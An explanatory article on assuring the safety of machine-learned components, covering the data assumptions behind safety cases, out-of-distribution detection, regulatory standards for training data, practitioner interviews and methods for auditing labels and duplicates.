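# Checking training data assumptions and detecting inputs outside them

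## What a safety argument assumes about data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes safety cases as the most widely used way to show that an autonomous system meets its safety requirements. For conventional software, the argument can rely on a written specification of what each component must do, but a machine-learned component has no written specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) treats the set of training examples as the specification. A safety case for such a component therefore includes claims about data, and a good test score supports the conclusion only to the extent that those claims are true.

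Developers can support the claims by checking the data before deployment and using a runtime monitor afterward. A runtime monitor is a component that tracks the system and triggers a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person, when an assumption appears not to hold.

### What lies under one claim

A developer might claim that a detector finds pedestrians in its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions (places, weather, users, sensors) under which a system should work. Here the ODD might be city streets between dawn and dusk, with no snow and one forward camera. As evidence, the developer might report that the model found 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. Inferring the claim from that result requires at least five assumptions.

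The images have to be relevant. Testing on photographs from a camera at a different height, or from roads the car will never use, measures performance on a different task. A developer can turn the need for relevance into a data requirement, a checkable statement about what a dataset must contain for the safety case to hold. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, lists such requirements. The brake's training data leave out heavy snowfall because it is outside the operational design domain (ODD).

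The data also have to cover the operational design domain (ODD). Coverage is the share of the ODD, or of combinations of its conditions, that a dataset contains. Combinations are usually harder to cover, since a dataset with many scenes of children and many scenes at dusk may have none of children at dusk. There are good reasons for some gaps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building this kind of safety case, gives the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, where gathering data is impracticable.

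Correct labels matter in both training and testing. In object recognition, annotators draw a box around each object and name it, and the National Academies note that a missing box or a wrong name can damage the trained model. If the test set contains the same mistakes, the 99% measures the model's agreement with the annotators, which may differ from its accuracy at finding pedestrians.

A safety argument also assumes that the test data are independent of the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set, so the researchers split the data by runway, with 22 runways for training and five others for validation.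 Randomly splitting a pedestrian dataset taken from video would cause the same problem, because neighbouring frames show the same person in the same place.

The remaining assumption is that operation will resemble training, and it concerns the future. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a definition that makes the dependence plain. The probability that a model fails is a sum over all possible inputs:

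P(failure) = Σ P(x) · 1[the model is wrong on x]

where P(x) is how often input x occurs in use and the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model fixes the bracket. The world fixes P(x). Suppose a model misses 1% of pedestrians in full daylight and 20% at dusk. If 5% of the test pedestrians appear at dusk, its measured miss rate is 1.95%. If 40% of the pedestrians it meets in service appear at dusk, the rate is 8.6%, although nobody has changed the model and every condition is still inside the ODD.

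### How operation can depart from training

Statisticians combine the last two assumptions into the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which is that training, test and operational examples all come independently from one distribution. Hodge and colleagues also call this the closed-world assumption, and they object that developers often make it for systems that will work in an open world. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to be drawn, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from some other distribution.

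The assumption can fail in several ways, and a safety engineer has reason to keep them apart.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a developer trains a vision model on daytime images and the operator runs it at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose a regulator decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians. Some of the model's answers are now wrong, although the street looks the same as before. A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect this change.

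New-class shift occurs when inputs belong to a class that was absent from training. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a frog shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", so neither answer is right.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Many call new-class shift "semantic shift", as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does, whereas Hodge and colleagues use the term to cover both new classes and concept shift. A bigger problem for safety is that *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, counts only new classes as OOD and treats covariate-shifted images as familiar, on the grounds that the classifier ought to cope with them. A good score under that convention is not evidence that a detector would flag a covariate shift such as nightfall.

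There is also no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues took test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened them in steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. They see no principled way to decide at which step the pictures left the training distribution, and they conclude that the only inputs unambiguously inside it are the training examples themselves. Anyone who builds an out-of-distribution test set has to choose where to draw the line, and the choice affects the result.

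### Inside the domain and still unfamiliar

Hodge and colleagues describe a set of nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. W contains C, the operational design domain (ODD). C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned. M has holes, which they label B.

One example is a traffic-sign recogniser for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside C because the developer never committed to handling it. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images is inside C, but the model may never have learned it, so it lies outside M. The sign in B is one that the model happened not to learn with the training settings the developer chose, which gave the best overall score.

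A check against the ODD rejects the Chinese sign and correctly accepts the other two, because both stand on European roads, where the car is meant to drive. The rare sign is inside the ODD but unlike the training data, so catching it requires a separate task, novelty detection, which compares the input with that data. Both checks may miss the sign in B. Hodge and colleagues count region B as OOD with respect to the model, but if the training set held enough examples of that sign, the input is within the training distribution and the model still gets it wrong.

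The picture simplifies real projects by putting M wholly inside C. When Dario and colleagues compared their 12,212 training images with the approach path that their landing system's ODD allows, only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside it. They discarded the rest before training.

ODD checks and novelty detectors also need different methods. An ODD check mostly applies rules to quantities specified in advance. For a driver-assistance system limited to motorways, daylight and good weather, the National Academies suggest checking location with satellite positioning, and light and fog with a camera, though they note that the camera-based check will itself make errors. To build an ODD check, developers collect examples from just outside the domain, on every side of it. The same approach is nearly paradoxical for a novelty detector, because developers who collect novel inputs will usually want to train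 on them, after which the inputs are no longer novel. Novel inputs, such as new kinds of vehicle or new objects on the road, also occur inside the domain, so even a perfect ODD check would not remove the need for a novelty detector.

Dario and colleagues ran both kinds of check on their runway model. The ODD check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges. The novelty check measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with extreme values that were rare in training. Without any monitor, the model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The ODD check removed 4.6 percentage points of that, the novelty check 4.1, and the two together 7.4, so they mostly stopped different errors. Together they also rejected images that the model had handled correctly, amounting to 27.5% of the test set. When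 the researchers added artificial fog, the ODD check did not help. Fog violates the written ODD, but the check used only position and attitude, which had not changed.

Neither check shows whether the model is right about a particular image. Guérin and colleagues point out that a model can classify a strongly brightened photograph correctly, in which case an alarm reduces availability without preventing an error. The model can also misclassify a photograph much like its training data, which even a perfect novelty detector would not flag. They would prefer to judge monitors by the errors they prevent. That seems like the right test of usefulness wherever correct answers are available for comparison. But a safety case also needs to specify where its evidence applies, and a lucky correct answer on an input far from the training data does not extend that range.

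### Thresholds and rare events

From here on, "detector" means a function that scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score might come from the model's confidence or from the distance to the nearest training examples.

Suppose a detector gives three familiar inputs unfamiliarity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.4, it catches both OOD inputs but also flags one familiar input. Its false positive rate, the share of familiar inputs it flags, is one in three. With the threshold at 0.7, it raises no false alarms but misses one of the two OOD inputs. Every detector has this trade-off between false alarms and misses. The usual summary figure, the AUROC, covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar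 one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector runs at only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, found cases in which a detector separated normal from abnormal scores well but did not reliably cross its alarm threshold in time. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are, which largely determines what an operator sees.

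Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector catches 95% of those 100 at a 5% false positive rate. Its AUROC is above 0.90, whatever the rest of its ROC curve looks like.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 50,090 alarms, 95 are right, which is 0.19%. The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With π for the share of inputs that are OOD,

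P(OOD given an alarm) = π · detection rate / (π · detection rate + (1 − π) · false positive rate)

Raising the detection rate to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only slightly, to 0.20%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 10,500.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. He imagined a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if every trace is detected, only two thirds of the alarms are genuine at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% are at one in 1,000. He expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before the genuine share fell that low. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) measured the same problem in software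 that looks for abnormal events in surveillance video. With each threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal frames, the median was about 31,931 false alarms an hour. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the alarm was on nearly all the time.

Benchmarks can hide this. The tests in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), a paper on training detectors with example outliers, used one OOD input for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, about 79% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct.

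The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption. Axelsson called his own base rates subjective, and nobody knows the true rate before deployment. The calculation also treats each input alone, but a strange object usually appears in many consecutive frames from a car's camera, so the system can wait for several alarms before acting. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the fallback, and is far higher if the car only slows a little than if it stops on a motorway.

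### Why the monitor belongs in the same argument

A developer has to verify three of the pedestrian claim's five assumptions before deployment (relevance, correct labels and independent test data), because a monitor is almost no help with them. If annotators left the boxes off people in wheelchairs, the model learns to ignore people in wheelchairs, and a novelty detector will not flag the images because they resemble the training data. A developer can check coverage only partly, by counting images for each condition on a list, because there is no way to count the conditions that nobody thought to list. No check on the dataset can establish that operation will resemble training, since the operational data do not exist yet.

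The monitor is meant to cover what remains. The argument is then roughly that the data checks show the test result holds for inputs like the training data, and that the monitor triggers a fallback often enough and soon enough when an input is unlike that data. The claim about the monitor needs evidence as much as the claim about the data checks. Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify the monitor's performance as a false positive rate at a stated detection rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector".

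A novelty detector is meant to make up for faults in the training data, but it also depends on that data to learn which inputs are normal, so faults in the data become faults in the detector. If Dario and colleagues had kept the 36% of images outside their approach path, their novelty check would have learned to treat those as normal too.

Using a monitor adds another assumption. Engineers estimate how well a novelty detector works by holding back some known novelties and counting how many it flags. The National Academies point out that this estimate is valid only if those novelties are a representative sample of future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. The safety case therefore has to stay open to revision after release. Hodge and colleagues ask for systems that log violations of their requirements in service, and for developers to revisit the training data, the ODD and the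 safety case when the logs show that an assumption has failed.

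## What standards require and what developers report doing

Researchers at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a six-stage method whose third stage deals with data. Its categories also appear in later guidance for road vehicles.

### From a safety requirement to a dataset

Before the data stage begins, engineers translate the system's safety requirements into measurable requirements on the model. For example, one might require the model to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and another might require it to do so regardless of the person's pose. The developer then works out what the data must contain so that a model could meet these requirements. If a vehicle will run at all hours, the developer might require samples in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and under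 urban street lighting.

Under AMLAS, developers consider four properties when they write data requirements, including relevance and completeness. Relevance is how well the data match the setting where the system will work. For a diagnostic model meant for UK hospitals, a developer might accept only X-ray images like those from the machines used there, because other machines process images differently and leave different artefacts. Completeness is how fully the data cover the operational design domain (ODD) along measurable dimensions such as weather or light.

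Balance concerns the proportions of different kinds of samples in the dataset. The guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for both sexes. Accuracy concerns the labels. A pedestrian takes up many pixels, so a developer who needs the position to within 50 cm has to tell annotators which part of the body to mark, such as the part nearest the roadway. Accuracy also depends on how annotators settle disagreements. The guidance cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which one model's errors fell by 30% when three retinal specialists set the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

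*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), an earlier source for the same properties, distinguishes balance, which depends only on the dataset, from completeness, which compares the dataset with the domain. A collection of animal photographs could have equal numbers of every species and still be incomplete if each species always appears against the same background.

The developer next writes a report justifying the requirements and generates three datasets, one for training and tuning, one for the development team's own tests, and one for verification. The people who assemble the verification data try to break the model with difficult but realistic cases, and they keep those cases hidden from the developers. Otherwise the developers could train on the failing examples until the model passed them, without fixing the more general weakness.

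Validation then compares the data with the requirements. For a recogniser of 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations to check. According to the guidance, most practical systems cannot have data for every combination. The developer has to identify the combinations with no data and explain why the system is safe without that data.

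The resulting argument is that the data requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. Counting images can support much of the second claim, but support for the first comes mostly from expert review and statistical analysis. The method sets no minimum number of images for any combination, so it cannot settle a disagreement between an assessor and the developer about how many foggy images are enough.

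Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, arrived at a longer list from a different starting point. They worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and began with DO-178C, the main safety document for aircraft software. Engineers who follow it check their low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code, for seven qualities such as accuracy and traceability. Banks and Ashmore treat the training data as a learned component's substitute for these instructions and work out what the seven qualities would mean for data. They end up with nine areas where a developer needs confidence. The data should:

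- relate to the intent of the high-level requirement
- contain no bias
- be sufficient
- be correct in form and in meaning
- address failures as well as normal operation
- be consistent with one another
- conform to standards
- be compatible with the computer that will run the system
- be verifiable.

Their fictional example is a drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground, using accelerometers, a laser altimeter and airspeed data. To account for sensor failures, the training data should include landings where the altimeter reads 100 feet but every other reading indicates that the drone is on the ground. They think it reasonable to prepare the model for one failed input out of four, but not for three at once.

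Consistency is harder. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, stray reflections can make the altimeter read high while the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the readings look like flight but are labeled "landing". Collecting more of the same data may not resolve the contradiction, and the designers may have to add a sensor. Checking the data can therefore uncover a fault in the system's design, which the four York properties do not directly address.

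Banks and Ashmore offer the list as a bare minimum. They show that each of the seven traditional qualities corresponds to at least one of the nine areas, and infer that the areas are necessary. That doesn't quite follow, because their mapping would still cover all seven qualities if "no bias" were removed. Bias surely belongs on the list, but for reasons that don't come from an aviation standard.

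Both lists are written for cases where developers can assemble a dataset before training. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, and its actions determine much of what it encounters. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted the York method to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), calling their version AMLAS-RL. They found that the four properties still apply but that the dataset generation step does not directly carry over. Developers instead write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.

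When the agent learns in a simulator, most of the properties become requirements on the simulator. It has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance). The training plan should address balance by encouraging the agent to explore and to revisit situations where appropriate. An assessor can inspect the simulator and the plan before training starts, but cannot count the situations the agent will practise, because they depend on what it learns during training. Evidence of coverage would have to come from records of the training run.

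### Rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices

The current international text for road vehicles is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. Developers who follow it define a dataset life cycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that verification checks a dataset against its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation if its specification is poor.

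Hawkins (2025) lists the main duties in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* and applies them to a hypothetical car that reads traffic signs. Developers must analyse how faults in the data could lead the system to violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirement it comes from. Hawkins works at York, and his data requirements follow the same four properties.

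His example is useful because the data do not fit the requirements very well. The car is for UK roads, and the requirements are for images that are representative of its own camera and show signs found on UK roads. The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads and a different camera. Hawkins accepts the camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical, and he removes the signs that do not apply in the UK. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* used a dataset of only German road signs, for a system meant for UK roads, as its example of data that are not relevant. Removing German signs solves only part of the problem, because the dataset still lacks any British signs that are not found on German roads.

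Another requirement calls for an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK regulations. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife are too rare in the images, so Hawkins merges them into one class. This balances the counts, but the model cannot tell one wildlife warning from another. That may be safe, but the justification would have to come from the safety analysis, not the counts.

The most demanding requirement is completeness, which calls for samples of each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins's levels for these give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes of sign, more than the number of images. Some combinations will not be viable, and developers can fill others with synthetic images, as Hawkins does after finding too few samples of heavy rain. He does not report how many combinations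 remain empty.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more weight on how the data are distributed. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) summarises the relevant objectives in EASA's guidance. Applicants for approval must write requirements for the completeness, representativeness and origin of all their training, validation and test data, then confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD. Data are representative if they follow the distribution that the specification gives for the input space, and EASA anticipates goodness-of-fit tests to check this. For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small cells and measuring the density of data in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) tries to make this approach practical when many conditions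 vary at once.

A dataset usually cannot be both representative in this sense and balanced. The pedestrian detector that does worse at dusk had a miss rate of 1.95% on a test set with 5% dusk images. If dusk is equally rare in service, that test set is representative. On a balanced test set, with 50% dusk images, the miss rate would be 10.5%. Balancing the training data can still make sense, because the model needs enough dusk images to learn from, but only the representative test set estimates the failure rate in service. Hawkins, too, wants balance in development data but not in verification data. His verification set contains extra images of extreme conditions, so its raw error rate would not estimate the rate in service either. A developer could instead report the error rate for each condition and estimate the overall rate by weighting each one by how often the condition occurs in service,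 if those frequencies are known.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. Providers must also take account of the system's particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. The wording is close to the York properties, but the article includes no measure of "sufficiently". In aviation, the requirements will reach developers through the sector's regulator, EASA, which has proposed detailed specifications in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

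The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar advice to medical device manufacturers. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), which the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators, calls for datasets representative of the intended patients and test data independent of the training data. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe in their applications how they collected and labelled the data and how well the data represent the intended patients.

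All four bodies of rules also cover the period after release.

| Text | Monitoring in use | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the safety argument, and validate and approve the system again after retraining | Voluntary specification |
| EASA guidance | Check that inputs stay within the ODD; record data for a continuing safety assessment | Guidance, with formal specifications proposed |
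| EU AI Act | Run a post-market monitoring system under a written plan | Law; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| FDA guidance | Monitor deployed models for performance and manage the risks of retraining | Recommendations |

Much of this monitoring is slower than a runtime monitor, which has to act on a single input within a fraction of a second. A developer could meet the duty to collect field data without having a detector in the vehicle, but field monitoring and runtime detection are complementary. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes monitoring under ISO/PAS 8800 as a continuous process that can lead developers to add safety measures during operation. A detector could be one of those measures.

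Most of the texts are still changing. ISO now marks its 2024 specification for revision. On 7 October 2026, it added the first part of a new series on the same subject, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, to its work programme. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its proposal, although the consultation closed in March. According to Unmanned Airspace, that proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA did add reinforcement learning to its separate concept paper in June.

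Under the EU AI Act, the earlier of the two dates applies to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and the later one to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before either date, Spain's supervisory agency issued a guideline on post-market monitoring (AESIA, 2025). It refers providers to international software-quality standards for choosing what to measure. The agency planned to update the guideline once the EU had approved the amendments to the Act.

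### What developers report

The closest look at how developers specify both data and monitors comes from interviews. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with earlier experience in industry. The researchers extracted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors, and sorted them into 17 challenges in six groups:

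- missing guidelines for selecting data
- an unclear design domain
- unsuitable safety standards
- lack of explanation for the model's decisions
- missing conditions for runtime checks
- the overhead of monitoring.

Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be and criteria for when it is complete. One developer asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another recalled a requirement to collect data in varying weather and wondered what it meant. Engineers fall back on what the researchers call "grown habits", ways of choosing data that worked before but aren't properly documented.

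Standards now require developers to answer such questions but mostly don't supply the answers. Five interviewees complained that the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the general standard for safety-related electronics in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. ISO/PAS 8800, published after these interviews, fills part of the gap with a chapter on data. But a developer who follows Hawkins's example would still have to decide how many dark images are enough. EASA's approach does give a proportion, if the applicant can say how often the system will operate in the dark.

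Practice also departs from the standards in the order of work. Under the York method, the developer describes the operating domain first and derives the data requirements from it. One of the 17 challenges Heyn and colleagues list is that the design domain instead depends on the available data. This can be safe. Banks and Ashmore, for example, suggest restricting where their drone may fly until its developers have collected data for other conditions. The danger is that the operator will use the system outside the domain the developer based on existing data.

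The standards require traceability from each safety requirement to the data, but the interviewees described a disconnection between the two. One noted that a requirement for images to contain a road does not specify what properties the road should have. Suppliers can make this worse by withholding details about a model. One interviewee's team could see only the model's inputs and outputs for this reason. Such a team will struggle to work out how the model might fail, and if it cannot relate the model's confidence scores to actual errors, those scores are a weak basis for an alarm threshold.

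Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for runtime monitors. Monitors also use scarce memory and processing time on small embedded computers, and one interviewee said that passing detections through a second check had lowered the true positive rate. Even so, companies often ensure safety through a conventional monitor because their standards do not suit machine learning. One developer objected that safety now depended on the monitor instead of the model, when it should come from both together. A company that relies on the monitor in this way has less reason to check its training data for faults that a monitor would probably miss.

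Ten interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. Contacts at the companies proposed the candidates for interview. One interviewee, who works on automated driving, supplied seven of the 15 quotations in the results, including five of the eight about monitors. The complaints about limited computing power and a falling true positive rate both come from that person. The researchers reduced some sources of bias by having a second pair of researchers do the final coding and by presenting the themes to a focus group of 13 people, although three of them had also been interviewed.

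More recent interviews suggest that practical guidance is still lacking despite the new standards. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an industry study of data, ethics and compliance, found that general management standards such as ISO 42001 are often too high-level for the problems its interviewees described, and that companies lack a clear set of steps to follow. The study covers trustworthy AI in general, so it is weaker evidence about safety-critical systems than the interviews by Heyn and colleagues.

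*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a larger interview study, examined "data cascades", in which an early data problem goes unnoticed and causes compounding trouble later. Of the 53 practitioners interviewed in India, the United States and several African countries, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The most common trigger was the difference between tidy development conditions and the physical world, where cameras move and sensors get dirty, so the assumption that operation will resemble training fails.

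The 92% is the share of practitioners who had encountered the problem, not of systems that failed. The true share of practitioners may well be higher, because they can report only the cascades they eventually recognised.

Figures from hospitals cover a much larger sample, but they come from users of models, not developers. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their electronic records supplier. Among the hospitals with models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had done so for bias.

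A model can meet the FDA's advice on representative data and still have been trained on data from patients unlike a particular hospital's, so local testing matters. Roughly four in ten hospitals with models did not report doing any. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to evaluate locally, so local testing is probably least common where hospitals know least about the training data. The 61% is also hard to interpret as evidence of safety, because hospitals that answered "yes" did not report how many patients they had used, how recent the records were or whether the model had passed.

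## Audits of training data

Under the standards, data should be complete, representative and correctly labelled, but developers mostly have to find their own ways to check this. A computer can run some checks on a whole dataset in a few minutes, while others take an expert more than a minute per image.

### Rules for format, range and distribution

The easiest check compares every record with a set of rules. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, computes statistics for a dataset and infers a schema, which lists the fields with their types and permitted values. The developer then corrects the schema. With Great Expectations, another open-source tool, developers write the rules themselves, such as a rule that the field "speed" is never empty and always lies between 0 and 70. The developers of the SMIRK emergency brake also wrote tests for its data.

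Rules like these catch mechanical faults, such as a missing sensor reading or an altitude in metres where the model expects feet. They also catch data from outside the operational design domain (ODD). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* examines simulated encounters between aircraft, for which the ODD allows 0 to 40 seconds until the closest approach. The recorded times spanned 375% of that range, and some were negative, so a single range rule would have flagged the values outside it.

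A rule rejects only the values that someone thought to forbid. If a car was travelling at 30 but its speed was recorded as 50, the record passes because 50 is also a plausible speed. Rules inferred from the data also reproduce its faults. If the camera was dirty throughout the recordings, the inferred brightness range will fit images from a dirty camera.

Distribution rules compare two datasets, such as the training data and last month's deployment data. For a field with only a few possible values, the tool can measure the largest change in any value's share. If dusk images make up 5% of the training data and 40% of the deployment data, that change is 0.35, and a developer would want an alarm. But comparing one field at a time misses differences in how values combine. Every field could match even if only one dataset contained images of children at dusk.

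### Wrong labels

No range rule can tell whether a picture labelled "fox" shows a fox. Rereading every label is expensive, so auditors often use a model to choose which ones to reread. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a widely used way of doing this:

1. Split the data into parts (four in their experiments), train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every example has predictions from a model that never trained on it.
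2. Calculate a threshold for each class. For "dog", this is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to examples labelled "dog".
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their own threshold, and take the most probable of these as the likely true class. If it differs from the given label, the example is a suspected error. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
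4. Count the suspects for each pair of given and likely labels, then scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. The result estimates, for instance, how many "foxes" are really dogs.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog. A picture labelled "fox" is suspected of being mislabelled if the model gives it a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.9 for dog. If the probabilities are 0.3 for fox and 0.7 for dog, it is not suspected, even though dog is still the likelier class, because 0.7 is below the dog threshold. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that tends to be overconfident about one class.

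The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This holds reasonably well when annotators confuse leopards with jaguars, but not when they miss pedestrians mainly in dark images, because the error then also depends on the image.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to audit ten well-known test sets. They showed each suspect to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. For six of the sets, the results were:

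| Test set | Contents | Suspects | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |

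QuickDraw, a set of sketches, had the highest rate of label errors, at 10.12%, which the researchers estimated from a sample of the suspect labels. The average over all ten test sets was at least 3.3%. If 3.3% of the labels in a test set are clearly wrong, a model that classifies every example correctly scores 96.7%, and a model that scores 99% must match some of the wrong labels.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the original and corrected labels and found that the ranking hardly changed, a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. The ranking did change on the subset of images where the workers had agreed on a different label. On the corrected labels for that subset, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on a test set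 with about 9% of its images mislabelled, compared with 2.9% in ImageNet. They suggested that this happens because large models learn the annotators' habits along with the task.

The selection of the subset may explain part of the reversal. ResNet-50 flagged the suspected label errors in ImageNet, and an image entered the subset only if the workers preferred the label that ResNet-50 had predicted. Models similar to ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. Auditors comparing models on corrected labels should probably not use one of those models to select which labels to correct.

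Confident learning also misses many errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged, and the experts found label errors in 16% of those 1,000. Unflagged images far outnumber flagged ones, so they contain about three quarters of all the errors, and the true error rate is nearer 20% than 6%. Most of the missed errors were in images that suited two labels equally well, but the method also missed about 60% of the errors in images with one clearly better label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 do not match the ones people recognise.

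The method also cannot find consistent errors, because the model learns to predict them and the wrong labels don't look suspicious. To find these errors, an auditor would have to compare the labels with the written labelling instructions, or have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

### Copies in the training and test data

A test example that duplicates a training example can have a correct label and plausible values, so the checks above will not catch it. To find exact copies, developers compute a short fingerprint of each file and look for matches. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off. If 10% of the test images are copies of training images, a model that gets 80% of new images and every training image right will score 82%.

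Even widely used datasets contain duplicates. Northcutt and colleagues found several duplicate images in Caltech-256, a collection of photographs from 2007, that they had not seen reported before. They did not measure how many appeared in both the training and test data.

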